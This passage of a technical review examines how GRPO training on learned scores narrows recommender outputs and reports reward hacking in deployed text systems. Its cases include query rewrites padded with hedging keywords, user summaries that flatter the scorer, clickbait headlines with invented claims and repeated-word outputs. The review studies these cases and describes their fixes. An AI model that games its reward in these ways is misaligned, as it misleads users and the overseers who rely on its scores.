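The table shows the number of distinct top-1 items after training, with HR@10 in brackets.

| Reward | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
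|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT start) | 1,317 (0.0851) | 857 (0.0899) | 840 (0.0473) | 463 (0.0487) |
| Item mean only | 32 (0.0318) | 346 (0.0816) | 15 (0.0306) | 130 (0.0440) |
| Weight 2 | 358 (0.0737) | 479 (0.0871) | 46 (0.0357) | 145 (0.0486) |
| Weight 1 | 837 (0.0843) | 544 (0.0888) | 169 (0.0418) | 168 (0.0496) |
| Weight 0.75 | 1,075 (0.0848) | 597 (0.0894) | 264 (0.0443) | 186 (0.0495) |
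| Weight 0.5 | 1,349 (0.0850) | 663 (0.0895) | 364 (0.0456) | 205 (0.0501) |
| Weight 0.25 | 1,624 (0.0841) | 765 (0.0904) | 552 (0.0439) | 232 (0.0507) |
| Weight 0 | 1,830 (0.0813) | 829 (0.0904) | 699 (0.0433) | 266 (0.0506) |

The policy would score highest by recommending the same item to everyone if the item mean were the only reward. When trained on that reward with Semantic IDs, it came close to doing so, ranking only 32 items first across all beauty users and 15 across all sports users. It kept more variety with Atomic IDs, but about tripling the learning rate reduced the Atomic ID counts further, to 194 for beauty and 50 for sports.

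The mean-only runs probably exaggerate the effect of the item mean in normal training. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even small differences between item means can strongly affect training when the reward contains nothing else. In the weighted runs, the reward also includes the residual, as the original score does. Each reduction in the item mean's weight still increased the number of distinct top-1 items in all four settings. This consistent response is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the mean-only result.

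The policy's recommendations also fit this explanation. Li and colleagues ranked the catalogue by item mean and looked up each user's first recommendation in that ranking. With Semantic IDs, training on the original score moved the average first recommendation from the 84th to the 90th percentile on beauty and from the 91st to the 97th on sports. The shifts with Atomic IDs were similar.

Much of the effect comes from a small number of items. Another experiment lowered the scores only of items whose mean was above a threshold, each by the amount its mean exceeded the threshold. In the three-user example, a threshold of 5 lowers A's scores by 2 and leaves B and C unchanged, which puts C first for user 3. Applied to the top 1% of items by mean, this correction recovered 27% to 44% of the gain in distinct top-1 items that comes from fully removing the item mean. The top 1% was only 79 items on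 beauty and 101 on sports, but these items made up 18% to 29% of the policy's scored outputs. Correcting the top 10% recovered 63% to 77% of the gain, and correcting the top half 91% to 99%.

None of these experiments shows what share of the original collapse the item mean caused. On beauty with Semantic IDs, training on the item mean alone reduced the number of distinct top-1 items by 1,285 relative to the SFT start, while training on the residual alone increased it by 513. If these effects were additive, training on the full score would have reduced the number by 772, but it fell by 480, so the separate results can't be used to divide the collapse between the two components.

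In at least one setting, the item mean is only part of the cause. On sports with Atomic IDs, training on the residual alone still cut distinct top-1 items from 463 to 266, a 43% fall that meets the definition of exposure collapse. The random reward left 459 in the same setting, so the residual must narrow the recommendations too.

### Whether a high item mean reflects quality

An item may score well with everyone because it is good. In *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that popularity combines item quality with conformity, the tendency to follow other people's choices. In many of the datasets they examined, more popular items had higher average ratings, so removing popularity entirely would discard useful information. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that some items are unpopular because they are poor or appeal to few people, and that Netflix deliberately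 includes some general popularity in its personalised video rankings.

The item means do help predict what people will choose. Li and colleagues gave every user the same list of the items with the highest means. Its HR@10 was about a fifth of that of SASRec's own rankings on beauty, and half on sports (0.0193 against 0.0381). Ten random items would score about 0.001 on either catalogue. The objection is therefore much stronger for sports.

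But this test measures purchases, which are an unreliable guide to quality. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) points out that people often cannot judge a video until they have watched it, so they may use its popularity as a clue and choose a worse one. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in ratings. In some datasets, popular items did not have clearly better ratings, and many items received lower ratings when they were more popular. A 2017 simulation study, *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, found that some popularity bias can raise average quality if users also explore enough, but that it amplifies early chance differences if they explore too little. The hidden item in an HR@10 test comes from the same kind of log as the training data, so a product that sold well because of its exposure counts as a correct recommendation in both training and testing.

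Experiments with ordinary recommenders suggest that removing popularity does lower ranking quality, but often only modestly. Pembek, Klenitskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Sequential Recommendations with Sparse Prior-Regularized Objective*, trained SASRec with log popularity as a separate term and dropped that term when making recommendations. Across five datasets, top-ten coverage rose by 6% to 20%, while NDCG@10 fell by 1% to 5%. Cheng found a larger effect on ranking order in the Alibaba data. Adding recent popularity back to the scores at full weight raised NDCG over the top 50 items from 0.170 to 0.214, but cut coverage from 99% to 73%. The share of wanted items that made the top 50 barely changed, so popularity mainly improved their order.

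A policy has already learned about popularity during supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins. In the three generative recommenders that *Echoes in Filter Bubble* examined, the most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of the recommendation lists, and enlarging one of the models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Bringing Reasoning to Generative Recommendation Through the Lens of Cascaded Ranking*, that such models give common identifier tokens more probability than the test data justify. A reward that includes the item mean may therefore add to a preference for popular items that is already too strong, even if the mean reflects quality.

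The weighted runs fit this view. In all four settings, HR@10 was highest with the item mean at half weight or less. With Semantic IDs, half weight was better than removing the mean completely, so keeping some of the shared score helped. With Atomic IDs, removing it completely barely lowered HR@10. Several of these differences are small. On beauty with Semantic IDs, half weight improved HR@10 over the original score by only 0.0007.

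## How training turns a shared preference into a collapse

A policy trained on SASRec's scores puts far fewer different items first than SASRec does. This collapse does not maximise the reward. The highest-scoring item for any user is the one SASRec ranks first, so a policy that got the maximum reward for every user would be as varied as SASRec. The KL penalty hardly changes this, because its weight is 0.001 and the scores differ by whole points. The collapse must therefore come from how GRPO updates the policy, using one small group of candidates at a time.

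### One update with four candidates

Suppose the policy generates four products for a shopper with a beard. The table splits each score into its item mean and residual, and gives the advantage GRPO computes from the four scores.

| Candidate | Item mean and residual | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 8 + 0 | 8 | 1.07 |
| Hand cream | 7 − 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.39 |
| Beard oil | 3 + 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
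| Nail file | 2 + 0 | 2 | −1.63 |

The beard oil suits this shopper best because it is the only candidate that scores above its own average. But GRPO reinforces the shampoo about six times as strongly. It also reinforces the hand cream more than the beard oil, even though the hand cream scores lower for this shopper than for most people. *CoRPO* (2025), which proposes a change to GRPO, describes a related weakness in which GRPO can reinforce a failed output when rewards are graded. According to the paper, this contributes to premature narrowing.

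The beard oil gets a positive advantage only because the nail file lowers the group's average. If the policy had generated just the other three products, the average would be 6.83 and the beard oil's advantage would be −0.98. As training removes low-scoring items from the groups, it can go from slightly encouraging a product with a middling score to clearly discouraging it, even though the product's score has not changed.

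So far, the policy is only following the scorer, which also ranks the shampoo first for this shopper. The example needs more shoppers to show how the policy's choices diverge from the scorer's.

### How the updates add up across users

If the beard oil's residual rises to 6, it scores 9 and SASRec ranks it first. The advantages become 0.98 for the beard oil and 0.61 for the shampoo, so this shopper's updates favour the right product. If the policy also generates the same four products for nine other shoppers, whose residuals are all zero, the shampoo's advantage is 1.18 and the beard oil's is −0.78 for each of them. Over the ten shoppers, the shampoo's advantages sum to 11.2 and the beard oil's to −6.1.

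SASRec is frozen, so the other nine shoppers don't affect its ranking for the bearded shopper. The policy is still learning, and it uses the same parameters for everyone, so an update for one shopper also shifts the probabilities for others. Each update for the other nine favours the shampoo over the beard oil by 1.96, while the bearded shopper's own update favours the beard oil by only 0.37. If a little over 2% of each of the nine updates carries over to him, the shampoo becomes more likely relative to the beard oil for him too.

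Updates that favour the shampoo add up across shoppers. Personal preferences differ, so updates that favour beard oil for one shopper or nail varnish for another get little support from the rest. A policy could still learn these preferences from enough examples of each, but GRPO directly reinforces only the items that the policy generates. In the beauty runs, SASRec graded about 344,000 outputs. Even with only one history per test user, there are 123 million possible user-item pairs, so training covered at most about one pair in 360.

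Coverage was also very uneven. The 79 beauty items with the highest means averaged about 780 or more appearances among the scored outputs, compared with 36 or fewer for the remaining items. The scored outputs therefore provided plenty of evidence that certain items score well in general, but little about which of the others suit a particular person.

This account is partly inferred. Li and colleagues used weighted runs to test one part of it, that a larger item mean in the reward produces a narrower policy. They did not measure how much an update for one user changes the recommendations for another, so the evidence for that step comes from related experiments.

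### Evidence that updates carry over

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*. They trained a recommender with 1.5 billion parameters on five Amazon datasets, using GRPO and the exact-match reward with a ranking penalty. Then they ranked every item in the catalogue for each test prompt. Reinforcement learning improved the top of the lists but made them worse further down. On office products, NDCG@10 rose from 0.116 to 0.126, while the share of users whose next item was in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

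They attribute the loss to accumulated penalties. Each history in the data has only one recorded next item, so whenever that item is among the sixteen candidates, GRPO lowers the probability of the other fifteen, even when they are sensible recommendations. Black printer ink, for example, might be a plausible candidate for many office shoppers but rarely the recorded choice. The penalties from all these shoppers add up and lower its probability for similar shoppers, including some who do buy ink next.

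Several experiments support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues removed the negative advantages, both the loss and the gain at the top disappeared. When they kept only the negative advantages, the loss at least tripled. Losses were largest for users whose next item received the most penalties, and the team could identify these items from the SFT model before reinforcement learning began. They also added a term to the training objective that preserved the SFT model's ordering of items outside the sixteen candidates, which recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost on office products.

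This effect accumulates in the same way but in the opposite direction. An exact-match reward mostly penalises items that the policy generates for many users, whereas a collaborative score rewards items with a high item mean. This difference could help explain why the rule-based reward increased variety on beauty in Li and colleagues' study, though not why it slightly reduced variety on sports. But Chen and colleagues measured recall rather than exposure, and did not train on a learned score.

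Results on math problems suggest that carry-over is a general property of these models. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on problems with checkable answers. GRPO gets no signal from a problem while every sampled answer is wrong. Yet the models gave fewer different answers to their unsolved problems than they had before this training, with the same number of attempts. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from the solved problems.

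### The older finding from machine translation

Researchers had suspected years earlier that reinforcement learning might mainly strengthen what a language model already preferred. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English system on a reward based on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The system's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

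One explanation is that a model mostly samples words that already have a high probability, and a reward that is always positive raises the probability of whatever the model samples. Probability therefore concentrates on the words that were most likely at the start. In simulations of a single word choice, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started as the second most probable.

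In a later paper, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) also found that probabilities became more concentrated, but the improvements in translation did not depend on this. When they adapted a system to a new type of text, informative rewards raised BLEU by up to 6.7 points, while a constant reward gave no notable improvement. Correct words could also rise from low ranks if training sampled unlikely words more often or subtracted an average reward from each reward.

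Under GRPO, a constant reward has no effect, because every output's advantage is zero, but a milder preference for likely outputs remains. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that writes mathematical proofs, with a reward from software that checks each proof. GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, and it almost never raised the rarest ones. With many attempts per theorem, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the original. Since the reward was reliable and GRPO's formula does not favour likely outputs, He and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimiser. With two passes over each batch of proofs, the model solved 8,008 training problems instead of 7,860, although that run also had a stronger KL penalty.

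In recommendation, the likely outputs are often popular items, so this bias could add to a collapse. But growing certainty is not enough to cause one. Chen and colleagues found that the entropy of their policy's item probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats on office products. They point out that concentrating a user's probabilities without changing their order leaves every rank the same, so it also cannot change which item comes first or how many different items come first across users. This holds exactly for Atomic IDs, but with Semantic IDs, sharpening each code's probabilities separately can change the order of some items. When the number of distinct top-1 items with Atomic IDs on sports fell from 463 to 168, training must therefore have moved new items above the items it had previously ranked first for many users.

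### How the policy draws its candidates

Tan and colleagues compared three ways of generating the 16 candidates in each group. Ordinary sampling draws 16 answers independently. Dynamic sampling draws 24 and keeps 16, starting with the correct item if it appears and then choosing as many different items as possible. Beam search produces 16 different items directly. All the runs in the table used the exact-match reward.

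| Method | Industrial HR@10 | Industrial NDCG@10 | Toys HR@10 | Toys NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
| Dynamic sampling | 0.1540 | 0.1122 | 0.0901 | 0.0574 |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.1447 | 0.1044 | 0.0820 | 0.0498 |

With ordinary and dynamic sampling, the share of distinct items in each group fell sharply during training. As the policy concentrated its probability on fewer products, it generated them repeatedly, which left GRPO fewer alternatives to compare. Beam search avoided the repetition and gave the best accuracy on both datasets, even though dynamic sampling generated 50% more candidates. Accuracy on industrial products also improved as Tan and colleagues increased the group size from four items to 32.

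The exact-match reward contains no item mean, so these results show that GRPO can narrow a policy's outputs without one. But the narrowing here is among the candidates for a single user. If a policy puts nearly all its probability on beard oil for one shopper and on a nail file for another, it will generate repeated candidates for each shopper but still rank a different item first for each.

*Efficient Generative Retrieval for E-commerce Search with Semantic Cluster IDs* (2026) also reports a loss of variety within a single list, in this case product search results. Standard GRPO slightly improved the click hit rate for the first result but lowered it for the top ten, where similar candidates displaced more varied ones.

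Li and colleagues used a randomised beam search that gave each group sixteen different items, so repetition cannot explain the collapse they observed. But beam search still favours items the policy already ranks highly, and it can easily miss the best match. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the user's actual next item was among the sixteen candidates for 24% of beauty prompts and 11% of sports prompts at the start of reinforcement learning. An item outside the group gets no direct reinforcement, however high its score would have been.

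### Changing the optimiser

If the collapse came mainly from how GRPO computes advantages, changing that calculation should prevent it. Li and colleagues tried three variants of GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score but does not divide by the standard deviation. Another variant uses the raw score as the advantage. The last keeps the standard formula but generates only two candidates per prompt, so training uses an eighth as many outputs. The table gives the number of distinct top-1 items after training on SASRec's scores.

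| Method | Beauty, Semantic IDs | Beauty, Atomic IDs | Sports, Semantic IDs | Sports, Atomic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT start) | 1,317 | 857 | 840 | 463 |
| Standard GRPO | 837 | 544 | 169 | 168 |
| Dr. GRPO | 956 | 547 | 155 | 167 |
| Raw score as advantage | 637 | 616 | 239 | 175 |
| Groups of two | 696 | 720 | 152 | 170 |

Every variant reduced variety in every setting, and nine of the twelve results meet the 30% definition of exposure collapse. The three exceptions are all on the beauty dataset, where the two-candidate variant with Atomic IDs had the smallest fall, 16%. None of the variants convincingly fixes the problem. Dr. GRPO kept 119 more items than standard GRPO on beauty with Semantic IDs, but it made almost no difference with Atomic IDs and did slightly worse on the sports dataset with Semantic IDs. The raw-score and two-candidate variants also lost accuracy that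 standard GRPO preserved.

The four-candidate example suggests why these changes help so little. Dr. GRPO would give the shampoo an advantage of 2.4 and the beard oil 0.4, while the raw scores would give them 8 and 6. The shampoo gets the largest push either way because it has the highest score. With only two candidates, the standard formula gives the higher-scoring one +1 and the other −1, so a shampoo that narrowly beats a beard oil gets as strong a push as one that beats it easily.

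The learning rate matters more. Li and colleagues trained Atomic-ID policies at three rates with three rewards, leaving these numbers of distinct top-1 items:

| Reward | Beauty, 0.0000003 | Beauty, 0.000003 | Beauty, 0.00001 | Sports, 0.0000003 | Sports, 0.000003 | Sports, 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 858 | 878 | 793 | 460 | 459 | 356 |
| SASRec's score | 776 | 544 | 482 | 337 | 168 | 133 |
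| Item mean only | 705 | 346 | 194 | 326 | 130 | 50 |

On sports at the lowest rate, SASRec's full score left nearly the same number of items as the item mean alone, 337 against 326. The relative gap widened at each higher rate. One would expect this if a policy learns the shared part of the score first and the personal part later. The beauty results fit this explanation less well, since the full score did only about half as much damage as the item mean even at the lowest rate.

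A policy that had fully learned the personal part should also recover some of SASRec's variety. Within the range tested, though, variety under SASRec's scores kept falling as the learning rate rose. But a high learning rate is a poor substitute for longer or more thorough training, because it narrows the policy even when the reward is random. Whether longer training would eventually reverse the collapse remains open.

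The random reward gives a rough estimate of how much of the collapse comes from the training procedure alone. At the main (middle) rate, it left variety almost unchanged, so nearly all of the collapse depended on SASRec's scores. At the highest rate, the random reward removed 64 items on beauty and 107 on sports, while SASRec's scores removed 375 and 330. If the two effects simply add up, the training procedure alone accounts for about 17% of the loss on beauty and 32% on sports.

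These percentages probably understate the optimiser's role, because random pushes largely cancel across users while pushes from a shared preference accumulate. The collapse comes mainly from combining a score that has a shared component with a policy that learns shared parameters from small samples. Changing the reward is more promising than changing how the policy learns. Halving the weight of the item mean increased variety in all four settings without lowering HR@10. Changing the advantage formula left most of the collapse in place, and lowering the learning rate reduced it mainly because the policy learned less.

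## The same failure in words and identifier tokens

A policy that writes headlines, profiles or search queries can raise its score the same way by using a word or phrase instead of a popular item, as long as that word or phrase raises the score in most contexts. A sentence can also mention both shampoo and beard oil, while a shopper's first recommendation can only be one of them.

### How one score reaches every word

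GRPO computes one advantage for each text and applies it to every token in it. Suppose a policy writes short descriptions of a ramen restaurant, and the scorer adds 2 points for the word "amazing", regardless of the business being described.

| Description | Score for content | Full score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing rich broth | 3 | 5 | 1.41 |
| Rich broth | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Amazing food | 1 | 3 | 0 |
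| Nice food | 1 | 1 | −1.41 |

The advantages of the descriptions containing each word add up to 1.41 for both "amazing" and "broth", so training on this prompt alone reinforces the empty word as much as the informative one. If the policy also describes nine other businesses, such as a tailor or a garage, and the scores follow the same pattern, the total for "amazing" rises to 14.1, while "broth" stays at 1.41 because it doesn't appear in the other descriptions. In longer texts, the advantage also applies to many words that had no effect on the score. Those effects mostly average out, unless a word tends to appear with a high-scoring one.

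The bonus can reflect how users actually click. *PushGen* (2025), a system for writing push notifications about videos, learned from clicks, which often rise substantially when a notification names a pop idol or gives a specific number. A scorer that rewards these details is therefore right about clicks, but a policy trained on it could add names and numbers that the video does not support. *PushGen* therefore held off on reinforcement learning and used the scorer only to choose between finished notifications.

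In other cases the scorer credits a word with clicks that something else attracted, such as the picture in an advertisement. Meta avoided this in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) by training its scorer on pairs of advertisements that differed only in their body text. But a word that does raise clicks on most advertisements would still raise the score.

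### Repeated words in headlines and explanations

In an early case, *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used a scorer to train a model to write sensational headlines for Chinese news. The scorer was trained on headlines that had drawn many comments, with headlines from a summarisation model as counterexamples. It receives only the headline, so any word it overrates gets the same undeserved credit whatever the article says. It was also only 65% accurate on 100 headlines labelled by people, compared with about 50% for guessing.

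Reinforcement learning on this score produced a headline about ten design principles for wearable devices that ended, in translation, "this message message pity introduction". The scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. To prevent such output, Xu and colleagues mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of real headlines:

loss = (1 − s) · L_RL + s · L_imitation

Here s is the scorer's rating of the real headline, so the policy imitates the real headline when it is sensational and relies on reinforcement learning when it is dull. Most real headlines scored near zero, so reinforcement learning got 76% of the weight on average, and a few unnatural phrases remained. Dropping training headlines that scored below 0.1 worked better. Annotators then judged 60.8% of the model's headlines sensational, compared with 51.8% for a fixed equal mix and 42.6% for imitation alone. Fluency was 79.4% for both mixtures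 and 80% for imitation alone. A fixed weight on imitation was therefore enough to keep the text fluent, and varying the weight mainly made it more sensational.

Generic wording can also appear before any reward is applied. In *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn from users' reviews to explain recommendations. Likelihood training, which is also used in supervised fine-tuning, minimises −Σ log p(w) over the words w of each review. When the model cannot tell which detail a reviewer will mention, this loss is lowest if its probabilities match the average frequencies. Suppose 30% of a ramen restaurant's reviews praise the food in general, and seven specific details account for 10% each. The general explanation is then the most probable, even though most reviews are more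 specific. This is why models write phrases such as "good food and good service". Most reviews are also positive, so these models praise even items that they predict the user will dislike.

The MMI framework (Maximizing Mutual Information), which Zhao and colleagues proposed as a remedy, fine-tunes such a model with a reward for explanations that carry information. The mutual information between an explanation X and a property Y of the recommendation is

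I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H is entropy. Y is either the predicted rating or an assigned feature, such as the sauce. If every restaurant gets the same sentence, the sentence reveals nothing about Y and the mutual information is zero, so in theory this reward discourages stock phrases. In practice, a neural network T has to estimate it from a lower bound:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_true[T(X, Y)] − log E_mixed[exp T(X, Y)]

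The first average covers explanations with their own ratings or features, and the second covers explanations with randomly assigned ones. The estimate is high when T can tell the two apart. The full reward adds two terms to keep the text readable:

r = r_MI + α · r_KL + β · r_entropy

The term r_KL is the negative KL divergence between the original model and the policy, and r_entropy is −Σ p(w) log p(w), which favours less predictable wording. Zhao and colleagues tested the terms on Yelp reviews. In the table, "match" is the share of explanations whose sentiment fits the predicted rating, or the share that name the assigned feature. BLEU measures how much the explanations overlap with real reviews.

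| Task | Reward | Match | BLEU | Sample output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | MI | 85.1% | 7.20 | Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious |
| Rating | MI + KL | 77.8% | 9.71 | Amazing food |
| Rating | MI + KL + entropy | 81.8% | 12.91 | The food is amazing and the service is top notch |
| Feature | MI | 90.1% | 5.63 | Sauce sauce good and sauce sauce great sauce sauce |
| Feature | MI + KL | 76.8% | 8.51 | The sauce was great |
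| Feature | MI + KL + entropy | 85.1% | 12.37 | The sauce was a little too sweet but the flavor was great |

Mutual information alone gave the best match but the worst text, even though Zhao and colleagues kept updating the estimator as the policy changed. The KL term restored the grammar but shortened the sentences, since a short sentence has fewer words that can differ from the original model's. The entropy term made the sentences longer again. In the feature task, the researchers also had to adjust the three weights during training. With fixed weights, BLEU reached only 8.11 and the sample output was again "The sauce was great".

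"Sauce" is the assigned feature, so the repeated word changes from one restaurant to the next. "Amazing" is closer to a popular item, because there are only five possible ratings and the word signals a high one for any restaurant. The repaired explanation in the rating task is grammatical but hardly more specific than "good food and good service", because a reward for matching the rating does not require detail. Naming a feature does not guarantee detail either. An older model, PEPLER-D, named the assigned feature in 88% of its Yelp explanations, more than any other model in the comparison, but mostly in sentences like "The food is good."

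### TikTok's query rewriter

The best-documented case in a working product is *CoRe*, TikTok's system for rewriting queries that people type just after watching a video. A language model with 7 billion parameters receives the query and the last video and writes a fuller query of up to 30 tokens. The search engine's relevance model then scores how well various videos match the rewrite, from 0 to 1. The reward combines the average scores for videos that users clicked (S_pos), videos they saw but ignored (S_neg) and five random videos (S_rand):

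r = (S_pos^1.1 / S_neg) · (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05

A good rewrite matches the clicked videos better than the others. The exponents on S_pos add up to 1.15, so raising S_pos by 10% while the other two terms stay the same raises the reward by almost 12%.

During a pilot, the reward kept improving while the rewrites grew longer each week and more of them hit the 30-token cap. The developers inspected the output and found that the policy had learned to hedge by naming several things the user might mean. For someone who searches for "apple" after watching a cooking video, it might write "apple pie recipe or apple cake or storing apples" instead of "apple pie recipe". The relevance model had a mild bias towards videos that shared words with the query. Clicked videos typically covered more topics than ignored ones, so extra keywords raised S_pos and left S_neg almost unchanged.

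The reward did not show that more and more rewrites were hitting the length cap and breaking off in the middle. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, to match what the search engine would use, so a rewrite that was cut off could score as well as one that ended properly.

This was reward hacking through broad keyword coverage rather than one repeated word. The added keywords could differ from query to query, so a count of the most common words across all rewrites might have looked normal.

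The developers noticed the drift because they also tracked four stability measures. Average length and the stop rate, which is the share of rewrites that hit the cap, gave the warning. The other two were the entropy of the ten likeliest next tokens, which falls when the model becomes too certain, and surprisal, the average negative log probability of the tokens it writes, which guards against a sudden breakdown. The developers then added a penalty to the reward:

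r_new = r · min(25/L, 1)^0.05 · 0.98^cut

L is the length in tokens, and cut is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. A 30-token rewrite that hits the cap loses only about 3% of its reward. But training compares the two best and two worst of 30 rewrites for each query, so a small deduction can change which rewrites the policy learns to prefer.

To test the penalty, the developers retrained the model twice on the same week of data and evaluated both versions on the following week.

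| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| S_pos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos / S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Average length | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Stop rate | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Top-10 entropy | 0.441 | 0.508 |
| Surprisal | 0.218 | 0.254 |

The penalty cut the stop rate by more than half. The higher reward is weaker evidence of improvement because *CoRe* includes the penalty in the reward. The lower stop rate alone would raise the reward by about 0.9%, roughly two thirds of the gain. S_pos does not include the penalty, so its 5% rise is better evidence that the shorter rewrites were more relevant.

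That rise also complicates the explanation of the hacking, because if hedging raised S_pos, discouraging it should have lowered S_pos. Hedging may have been an easy way to improve mediocre rewrites, which kept the policy from finding better ones. The developers based their explanation on inspecting the rewrites and did not test it by retraining with a relevance model that lacked the bias.

After the pilot, they made the stability measures part of an automatic gate. Each week, the system retrains the current rewriter on new logs and tests the result on the next week's. It promotes the new version only if the reward, S_pos and the ratio S_pos / S_rand all improve and all four stability measures stay within set limits. Over five months, it retrained the model 20 times and promoted 16 versions, rejecting one for a lower reward and three for instability. A gate based on reward alone would have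 promoted those three. They do not count as further cases of hacking, because their reward measures were roughly flat and the instability did not return when the system retrained on the next week's data.

Two other design choices limit the damage from a bad rewrite. The search engine keeps the original query and uses the rewrite as an additional signal, and training teaches the policy to leave the query unchanged when it scores well above every rewrite. In *SAGE* (2025), another query rewriter, the shortcut was to copy the original query, because modern search systems already handle most original queries well. *SAGE* subtracts a fixed penalty for an exact copy, but a policy could avoid the penalty by changing a single word.

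### User profiles, advertisements and suggestions

*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model at LinkedIn to summarise members for job recommendations. A larger, frozen language model receives the summary and a job posting and predicts whether the member applied. Here too, the first sign of trouble was length. The summaries grew rapidly, since a longer text is more likely to contain words that affect the prediction. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth. A penalty of 0.00001 · (length − 150)² for each summary over 150 tokens held the length near 150, even though a 250-token summary lost only 0.1 points.

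Arora and colleagues also found that the form of the reward mattered. One version gave 1 point for a correct prediction. Another rewarded confidence:

R = ±(log p(yes) − log p(no))

The sign is positive if the member applied and negative if not. In a published example, the confidence reward produced a summary that called the member "highly relevant to any job description" in three fields and described the relevance score as "extremely high". These statements are aimed at the scorer and add no information about the person's career. A language-model judge rated this version 75% for conciseness and 84.7% for accuracy, compared with 94% and 89.5% for the simpler reward.

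Such a boast could go into almost any profile with the fields changed. It should lower the reward for members who did not apply, who made up half the training examples. But Arora and colleagues clipped the reward to between −4 and 6, which may have weakened this penalty because a very confident summary could gain more than it could lose.

*DUET* trains its profiles on a reward with no such asymmetry. A frozen recommender predicts the user's rating from the profiles, and the reward is 1 − |actual − predicted| / M, where M is the largest possible error. Predicting a point too high lowers the reward as much as predicting a point too low. The paper reports no reward hacking, but its checks could miss stock phrases. One check measures how similar the user's profile is to the item's, and similarity would also be high if both used the same stock phrases. The other finds that 29% to 40% of the words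 in user profiles also appear in the user's history, but that overlap can include common words like "great".

Stock phrases are a concern in advertising because people stop responding to wording they have seen too often. Wang, Luo and colleagues at Baidu (2026) report in *RELATE* that reinforcement learning on predicted sales often settles on the same words, phrases and sentence templates. They find the most frequent phrases of two to ten tokens across the generated advertisements and subtract a fixed amount from the reward each time one appears. A five-token slogan contains ten such phrases (four pairs, three triples, two runs of four and the slogan itself), so its penalty can be ten times that of a common pair. An overused word incurs no penalty unless it is part of a common phrase.

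This penalty is the closest text equivalent of an exposure measure because it compares advertisements with one another. Wang and colleagues also apply it only to the tokens that form the common phrase. They still assign the predicted conversion rate to the whole text, because nobody can reliably divide it among the words, so a word like "amazing" would still receive reward. The complete system had a 9.19% higher rate of people clicking and then converting than Baidu's previous system, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

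*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) isolates the effects of individual parts of a system that writes personalised headlines. Without the system's quality reward, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the highest in the comparison, while a measure of whether the article supports the headline fell to 47.32. The policy was writing clickbait and invented claims. Removing a bonus for diversity made the headlines more alike without raising the click score, which fell slightly to 11.29. Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs overlap with each other, nearly doubled from 9.93 to 19.73.

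Suggested queries have similar problems. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found that a learned click score was far from sufficient on its own. Users respond differently to suggestions that mean nearly the same thing, so the scorer constantly has to rate wordings that were not in its training data. In *What to Edit Next*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to suggest image edits in Alibaba's Qwen app. They warn that a policy can exploit a click score with long, malformed or repetitive text. Their added rewards cover valid format, suitable length, closeness to the SFT model and diversity. The diversity reward is 1 minus the similarity of the two most similar suggestions in a list, because an average over all pairs can hide a near-duplicate.

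That reward only compares suggestions within one list, so a policy could earn it in full by showing everyone the same six varied suggestions. Even with the additional rewards, suggestions that did not fit the image, such as an edit to an object that was not there, rose from 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 3.7% after training on clicks.

*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) scores each query in a list separately and adds a shared advantage for the list's diversity. Weak suggestions therefore get less undeserved credit from strong ones in the same list, but all the words within a query still share one advantage.

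### How the evidence for words compares with the evidence for items

These cases leave little doubt that text policies exploit learned scores, but the evidence that they converge on a few popular words is much weaker than the evidence that item policies converge on a few popular items. There are no controlled runs for text like those by Li and colleagues. In these cases, nobody separated a word's average effect on the score from its effect in a particular context, or counted how many users received the same phrase before and after training. Most of the cases come from companies describing a problem they fixed in their own product, often with one or two sample outputs.

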